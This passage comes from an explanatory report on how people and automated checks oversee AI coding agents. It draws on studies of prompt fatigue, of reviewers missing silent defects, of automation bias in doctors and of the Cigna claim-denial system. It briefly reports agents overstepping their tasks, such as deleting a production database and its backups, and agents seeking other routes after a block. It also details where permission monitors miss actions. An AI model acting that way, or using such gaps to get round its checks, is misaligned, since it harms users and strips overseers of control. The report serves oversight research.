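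If that reviewer was about right, a perfect human reviewer would refuse only one prompt in 100. Claude Code users refuse three in 100. The two products require approval for different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that dangerous prompts may be about as rare as the targets that people missed most often in Wolfe's baggage experiment.

Users reject plans far more often (39%), perhaps partly because plans expose the mistakes developers care about most. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone the wrong way, while only 34% do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan shows a misunderstanding in ordinary language before the agent has done any work, whereas a single command rarely reveals one.

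Many users avoid some prompts by writing rules that let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule as of June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs any program it receives, so permission to run Python is in practice permission to do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command starting with "python".

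About 62% of Claude Code users had clicked "don't ask again" for a command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. These choices are deliberate, but fatigue can easily lead to them. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person who has clicked "Yes" 20 times may only be tired of clicking.

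A permission granted in such a moment can last for months. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. This doesn't show that skipping prompts makes damage more likely, because nobody knows how many users skipped them without harm.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

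Anthropic also tried to compare the actual harm done in sessions with manual approval and sessions with the automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harm and how severe it was on a ten-point scale, where seven meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database. An unrequested action at least that harmful appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

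The difference is large and held at every level of severity. But users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for "sensitive work", where a mistake is more likely to be serious. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses the automated check for all his own coding but approves actions himself when the work affects other teams. If many people do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval prevents them as well as the automated check does.

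The percentages also exclude sessions that Anthropic's systems didn't flag. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, and 63 in each group caused serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic would need the rate of harm across all sessions, and ideally a random choice of mode, to show that the check prevented harm. The experiment with the testers is much stronger evidence.

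### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

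Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In *The human in the loop illusion*, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber likewise considers the data more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything". But the technology site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

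More interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision. A user who sees approval prompts can object by refusing one, while a user who has turned them off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them, so about 9% of turns include a refusal. If the user also interrupts 5% of turns, they object in up to 14% of turns. An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9% of turns would interrupt more often but may object less often overall.

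Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input regardless of how people supervised them. Claude Code also started everyone with approval prompts at the time, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

People's reasons for interrupting agents suggest that they are paying attention, though mostly to the quality of the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, although a correction may prevent one. A developer who notices that the agent has chosen the wrong approach can still miss a command that exposes a password.

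*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards and tended to approve more of the remaining prompts without close review. This pattern is consistent with attention drift, but it could also occur if these developers had moved their attention from the prompts to the agent's output. Of all the developers surveyed, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

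The February data are more consistent with a better way of supervising than with neglect, since someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. But they don't show how many dangerous actions the watchers catch. Watchers can also divide their attention. The engineer at Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, and that kind of divided attention made Parasuraman's participants miss faults.

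How quickly a reviewer must step in also depends on whether the action can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API, which other companies' software uses to run its models, appear to be irreversible. A developer watching an agent can notice an ordinary coding mistake a minute later and undo it. But when an agent emails a customer or wipes a database, interrupting it helps only before the action is complete, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds.

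## How people check finished AI work

People who check finished work can usually take their time. There is always another test to run or page to read, so they have to decide when they have checked enough, and many stop when the work looks right.

### Why reviews stop early

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One student would ask a coding agent to build something, try a few functions and move on without reading the code. Another looked closely only when something wasn't working. A third had accepted the AI's output until it cited an article that didn't exist, which, the participant said, "snapped me out of it".

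Judging work by whether it runs is reasonable up to a point, because passing a test is evidence that the work is correct. If an agent makes 1,000 code changes, 200 of them faulty, and automated tests catch 150 of the faulty ones, then 50 of the 850 changes that pass are faulty. A change that passes therefore has about a 6% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% for an untested change.

But the tests couldn't detect the 50 remaining faults, which are probably harder for a person to spot too. Faults are also rarer after testing, and people are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. Good tests can therefore make the reviewer's job harder, even though they make the code safer.

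Clear, neat writing is weaker evidence that work is correct than a passed test. A person who hands in a clear, well-organised report has usually spent time on it, so readers learn to treat neatness as a sign of care. A language model can write just as neatly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept bad advice, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

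### Silent defects and visible failures

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each person completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automated checks before they could hand in each task. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

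In each round, the agent wrote code for three tasks. The code for one task was correct. The code for another had a defect that the checks didn't catch. The code for the third failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The order varied from person to person.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. In the version with the silent defect, the code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

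Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Few reviewers at work are reminded so quickly that code can pass its checks and still be wrong, so the first-round figure probably better reflects everyday checking.

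Neither figure is a general detection rate, because some defects were much easier to find than others. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking.

The researchers also traced how far people got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
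| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two defects that people fixed without going through the earlier stages. People were about as likely to do extra checking in both rounds, but their checks were more often useful in the second. They also became better at interpreting what they found. When they had evidence of the defect in front of them, they failed to recognise it on four of 15 tasks in the first round and one of 20 in the second. Once the researchers accounted for differences between tasks, only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically clear.

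On 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic. For instance, people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. An agent that misunderstood a requirement when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when checking. The more successful reviewers worked out what could go wrong and tested for it. One noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried a mix, and found that the code failed. Human review can also stop deliberate harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an open-source maintainer who refused malicious code from an AI agent.

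### Confidence and activity

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the code met every requirement. Of the 43 missed silent defects with a rating, 34 (79%) had a confidence rating of four or five out of five. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for people who fixed the defect and 4.12 for people who missed it, so asking these reviewers whether they were sure would have told a manager very little about whether they had missed it.

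Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. The ratings were also little use for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves higher did not check more.

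Measures of activity could also lead an employer to mistake a careful reviewer for an idle one. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Typing speed and cursor distance didn't distinguish the two groups. Those who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking.

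Some misses had little to do with attention, because closer attention is of limited help to someone who can't follow the code. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones. One participant admitted accepting code they didn't fully understand because it passed the tests.

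### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful, but a single success is enough to make them relax again.

The contrast is striking but rests on very few people. The 24 tasks came from 12 participants and the 11 tasks from six. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

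The result also calls for caution because participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure had sharpened their attention only briefly, their detection rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The six people in the smaller group may have been weaker reviewers, or they may have been in more of a hurry because the silent defect was always their last task of the round. Across all tasks, people did about as well after a visible failure as before it. A larger experiment would need to randomly assign the number of correct tasks that follow a failure.

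### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have studied the same problem by deliberately giving doctors wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate them on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

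Radiologists at every level did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced were misled least. Experience may protect doctors more fully in some settings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation, misleading output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancer cases, while advanced trainees did about as well as before.

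Later experiments used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

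The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. That gap understates the effect of the errors, because three of their six cases had no errors. If they did as well as the other group on those three, they averaged about 62% on the three with errors.

Neither the mammography experiment nor this trial measured how doctors would have done without AI, so they can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. The researchers did not add any errors to the system's answers. Readers can use the paper's counts to calculate the doctors' accuracy separately for the questions the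 AI got right and the ones it got wrong.

| Experiment | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced radiologists | 80% | 20% | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% | Not measured |
| 2025 trial in Pakistan | 85% | 73% (errors in half the cases) | Not measured |
| Chanda and colleagues, where the AI was right | 90% | – | 73% |
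| Chanda and colleagues, where the AI was wrong | – | 34% | 52% |

The AI's correct answers raised the doctors' accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and its wrong answers lowered it by about 18. At those rates, the AI would improve the doctors' overall accuracy if it was right more than about 53% of the time. It was right 87.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But patients whose cases the AI gets wrong are worse off than if the doctor had worked alone.

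Doctors often began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's, but in only eight of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. They seem to have stopped reviewing once they saw a citation that looked relevant, just as the programmers did once the checks passed.

The doctors had some reason to find supporting sources reassuring. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. These results also don't prove that citations caused doctors to accept wrong answers. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been on more ambiguous questions, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. To test whether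 citations have this effect, researchers could show doctors the same wrong answer and attach a supportive-looking source for a random half of them.

A longer explanation doesn't always make wrong advice more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

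When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis (25% to 31%). Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Some might have made the same mistake unaided, since the researchers counted any matching answer as following the AI. The list and the reasoning were about equally long, so length can't explain the difference. A list of alternatives may look as if someone has already considered them.

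Only the group with step-by-step reasoning clearly did better than the radiologists without AI, by 12 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. If so, it helps to give reviewers something they can check against their own knowledge.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those without AI had the right diagnosis in their top three 37% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5 alone scored 77%. When participants started out wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases.

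Only one of 69 initially correct answers became incorrect after a wrong suggestion. This is encouraging, but the 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with. If so, fewer than 69 were at risk from bad advice, and bad advice misled people at a higher rate than one in 69.

Teaching doctors to be more sceptical in general would therefore make them reject more good advice too. They need to know which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to show them. In the study, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.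 The lights gave them new information about where the errors might be, so the improvement doesn't show that they read more carefully.

### Lost attention and lost skill

A doctor who misses something while using AI may be relying on it at that moment, but one who has lost skill would also miss more without it. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

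Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, but doctors there still did some procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

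The drop is worrying, but the software may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. They adjusted for several differences and still found a decline, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. The study included only 19 doctors, had too few procedures to analyse each doctor separately, and had no data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera.

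The missing withdrawal times could help separate a lapse in attention from a loss of skill. If doctors had begun to withdraw the camera faster, they were probably looking less carefully, but if they took as long as before and recognised fewer growths, a loss of skill would be more likely. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so a change in how they searched seems more plausible than three months of occasional help erasing much of their ability to recognise an adenoma. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when the software was on. Doctors who got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth could carry that habit into procedures without it.

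According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", a phrase that covers both possibilities. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune*. A study by Okumura and colleagues points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it "a reassuring signal" for this kind of software.

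Researchers could test this directly by having the doctors watch recorded procedures without AI, first under normal conditions and then after a warning that some contain easily missed adenomas. Doctors who had only become less attentive should improve a lot after the warning. Those who had lost skill would still fail to recognise adenomas they were looking straight at. The first group would need to change how they work, while the second would need practice.

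### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Some organisations require a person to sign off on automated decisions but leave almost no time to check them. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. According to former employees, claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said it took only 10 seconds to process 50 claims.

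Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At one minute each, those would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is strong evidence that the doctors did not read most of the files, because nobody can open and read a medical record that fast. But the average can't show whether any particular claim got a proper review. Doctors who spent two minutes on one claim in 100 and no time on the rest would also average 1.2 seconds.

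A computer can correctly reject a claim that plainly breaks a valid rule, so a denial isn't wrong just because a computer made it. To find out how many denials were wrong, independent doctors would need to read the full files for a random sample of denied claims.

Appeals are a poor substitute, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case shows that the process could produce a wrong denial, but not how often it did.

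The speed doesn't demonstrate attention drift either. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. If so, the doctors hadn't gradually stopped reading the files, because the system never required them to read them. A fresh and conscientious doctor with the same screen and 1.2 seconds would have missed the same errors. Drift would be a better explanation if the doctors had once spent several minutes on each claim and had sped up while the claims stayed much the same.

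Time per case is most useful for ruling out a careful review, when a doctor spends less time on a case than the reading alone would take. Longer reviews would not prove that doctors were paying attention, since the programmers who missed silent defects spent almost six minutes on each task.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to turn down claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

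Patients filed a class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the named plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but let them amend those claims and allowed other parts of the suit to continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported.

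By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were also giving evidence for a second class action in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides in the California case asked for more time, with arguments until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

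## Sending fewer decisions to human reviewers

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many of them, an obvious remedy is to ask less often. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, has less attention left for the one that matters. On this view, each needless prompt makes every later check slightly worse.

The argument against sending fewer decisions to reviewers is that people can't stop actions they never see. Even a careless reviewer sometimes catches a problem, and running an action automatically removes that chance.

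Which argument wins depends on how much better people review when they get fewer requests, and on how many dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. Call the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches r when every action needs approval, and r′ when a filter has removed most of the requests. If the filter wrongly lets through a share m of the dangerous actions, the two together catch (1 − m)r′. The filter improves safety when:

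m < 1 − r/r′

A reviewer might catch 20% of dangerous actions when swamped and 80% when fresh. A filter that lightens the workload enough to keep this reviewer fresh could wrongly approve almost 75% of dangerous actions without review and still increase the share caught. For a careful reviewer who would improve only from 60% to 65%, a filter that wrongly approves more than about 8% reduces the share caught. The same filter can therefore help one developer and endanger another, depending on how much their reviewers improve with a lighter workload.

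### Turan's capacity model

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this trade-off for coding agents. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The share it sends is the escalation rate. The model's reviewer starts out perfectly reliable and then tires:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review 25, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review. Reliability is 60% at review 45 and reaches its floor of 20% at review 65. If 20 earlier harmless requests had never reached the reviewer, the action at review 45 would have come at review 25, and the reviewer would have caught it for certain.

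Turan applied the model to 125 actions.

| Reviewer capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything lets 57% through. The formula implies that this improvement comes from the guard's sorting, not from the smaller number of requests, and that a guard that sorts badly can do worse than no guard. If the guard picked 80 of the 125 actions at random, the reviewer would never see 36% of the dangerous ones and would catch an average of about 65% of the rest, or about 41% of the total. Reviewing all 125 would catch about 48%, if the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue.

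A rate of 64% is not a good target either, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. Dangerous actions are far rarer in ordinary work, so the safest escalation rate for that work is probably much lower.

The model's main weakness is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve, as the paper acknowledges, and no study has fitted it to human data. The finding that full escalation is not the safest policy follows largely from that assumption. The model also overestimates how attentive fresh reviewers are. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and a shorter queue can't fix inattention that is present from the start.

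### What happened when people got fewer prompts

Yan's experiment with real people and a simulated assistant gave no sign that fewer prompts made them more careful. Thirty-four participants answered all 18 prompts. For another 44, an automated check approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Participants with the automated check approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% for those who answered every prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Problems weren't rare among the prompts passed on, since they made up seven of the ten.

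Another 35 people set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts on average, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who answered every prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions when prompted.

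Perhaps setting the rules made these participants feel protected. They may also have differed from the other participants, because Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment. Eighteen prompts are too few to exhaust anybody, so the experiment can't show how much relief a developer who gets 200 would feel from seeing fewer. It does suggest that reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily help people who misjudge them.

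### Confinement, rules and plans

Confining an agent removes approval requests without relying on anyone's judgement when it acts. If an agent can't reach the production database, nobody needs to decide whether it may delete rows there. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it needs permission to go further. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to "fix the boundary first", for example by adding a scratch folder that the agent may write to.

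*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes similar approval rules for a system that runs scientific workflows with AI agents. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because an agent could otherwise change the settings that restrict it. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

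Confinement takes work to maintain. Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring and that a task requiring network access breaks the isolation. An agent can also do damage inside its permitted area, such as overwriting a week of work that the developer hasn't backed up.

Fixed rules can settle many of the remaining cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking anything that matches a "deny" rule, then running anything that matches an "allow" rule, and sending the rest to a person. A rule works as well on the two-hundredth command as on the first. But rules usually match the text of a command, and a broad "allow" rule can permit nearly anything, as it did for the developers who allowed every command starting with "python".

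Designers commonly decide which actions need human review by considering how easily each action could be undone and how much damage it could do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or novel, that affect outsiders, or about which the system has low confidence. Reid and colleagues also propose capping each reviewer's load. If requests exceeded the cap, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Without a cap, an organisation can keep adding agents and leave the same few people to handle the extra requests.

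Designers can also make an agent's actions safer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. Moving a file to a recycle bin needs less scrutiny than erasing it, because the user can recover the file if the move was a mistake.

Sorting actions by risk is hard. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Real people might agree more or less, but a company still has to choose how much risk it will tolerate. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on facts outside the command. A deleted database can be restored if there is a backup, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too.

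Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, which the user can rewrite before approving. The agent normally can't edit the code until then. One approval option also switches the session to the automated check, so a single click can accept the plan and remove most later prompts.

But a plan rarely lists every command, and the agent may discover something halfway through that changes the job. People also seem to want to check the work before it is finished. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, 81% of participants preferred confirming work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end, and doing so reduced completion time by 13.5%. These results concern speed and preference, so they don't show whether intermediate checks would catch more dangerous actions.

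### Claude Code's automatic mode

Claude Code's automatic mode combines several of these methods. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first applies the user's rules, then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the automated check. When this mode starts, Claude Code sets aside broad permissions, such as the one for Python, that would otherwise let commands skip the check.

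The check receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's commands other than simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the commands' output and the agent's explanations, so hostile text on a web page can't reach the check directly. However, this can also hide the source of a detail from the check. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the check can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

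The check that Anthropic tested had two stages. A fast filter flagged anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasoned about the flagged actions. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the cases where an agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, meaning the full check was better at telling good actions from bad, and the criterion rose from around zero to 0.85, meaning it needed stronger evidence to flag an action. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so these figures are rough.

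By default, the check blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and "terraform destroy", the command that wiped out Grigorev's course platform. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that users can clear many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does.

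The check should always block sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has said in the conversation. To send them anyway, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add its own absolute prohibitions to the check, and it can also write fixed "deny" rules that block an action before it reaches the check. The deny rules are more reliable because the check has to interpret its prohibitions as written language and can misinterpret them.

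Users can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The check should block any push until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and this can remove the message that set the boundary, so the user may keep relying on a limit that is no longer there.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the action turns automatic mode back on. If nobody is there to answer, as in some scheduled jobs, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with what it can do.

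One misunderstanding can cause three blocks in a row, because an agent that has just been refused often tries something similar. If each decision were independent, a check that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions would block three in a row only about once in 16 million attempts. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems. Users may therefore learn that these prompts are false alarms too.

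### OpenAI's and Cursor's versions

OpenAI's version for Codex relies more on confining the agent to a sandbox. Its automated reviewer considers only requests to leave the sandbox or to use tools and websites that need approval. The reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the output of the agent's commands as well as the user's messages, and it can look up missing facts. Trębacz and colleagues describe seven refusals. The agent found a safer route after four of them and asked the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

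Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also lets a small model review actions that its rules and sandbox haven't settled. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this model can open files before deciding, including any script the agent wants to run. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption.

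| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without the check | Reading, most edits in the working folder, and actions allowed by narrow rules | Actions that the sandbox and other settings allow | Actions covered by allowlists or the sandbox |
| Can the check use command output or files? | Generally no | Yes | Yes, it can open files |
| Response to repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | No fixed number given |
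| How often it blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Overstepping actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | No figure given |

These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the three products, because the companies tested different actions, and OpenAI's 9.7% comes from invented cases while Anthropic's 17% comes from real ones. A low blocking rate could also mean that a check is accurate or lenient, or that the sandbox has already dealt with most of the risk.

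### When the check is wrong

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same tasks: canceling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and branches. Many of the requests were vague about what the agent could touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

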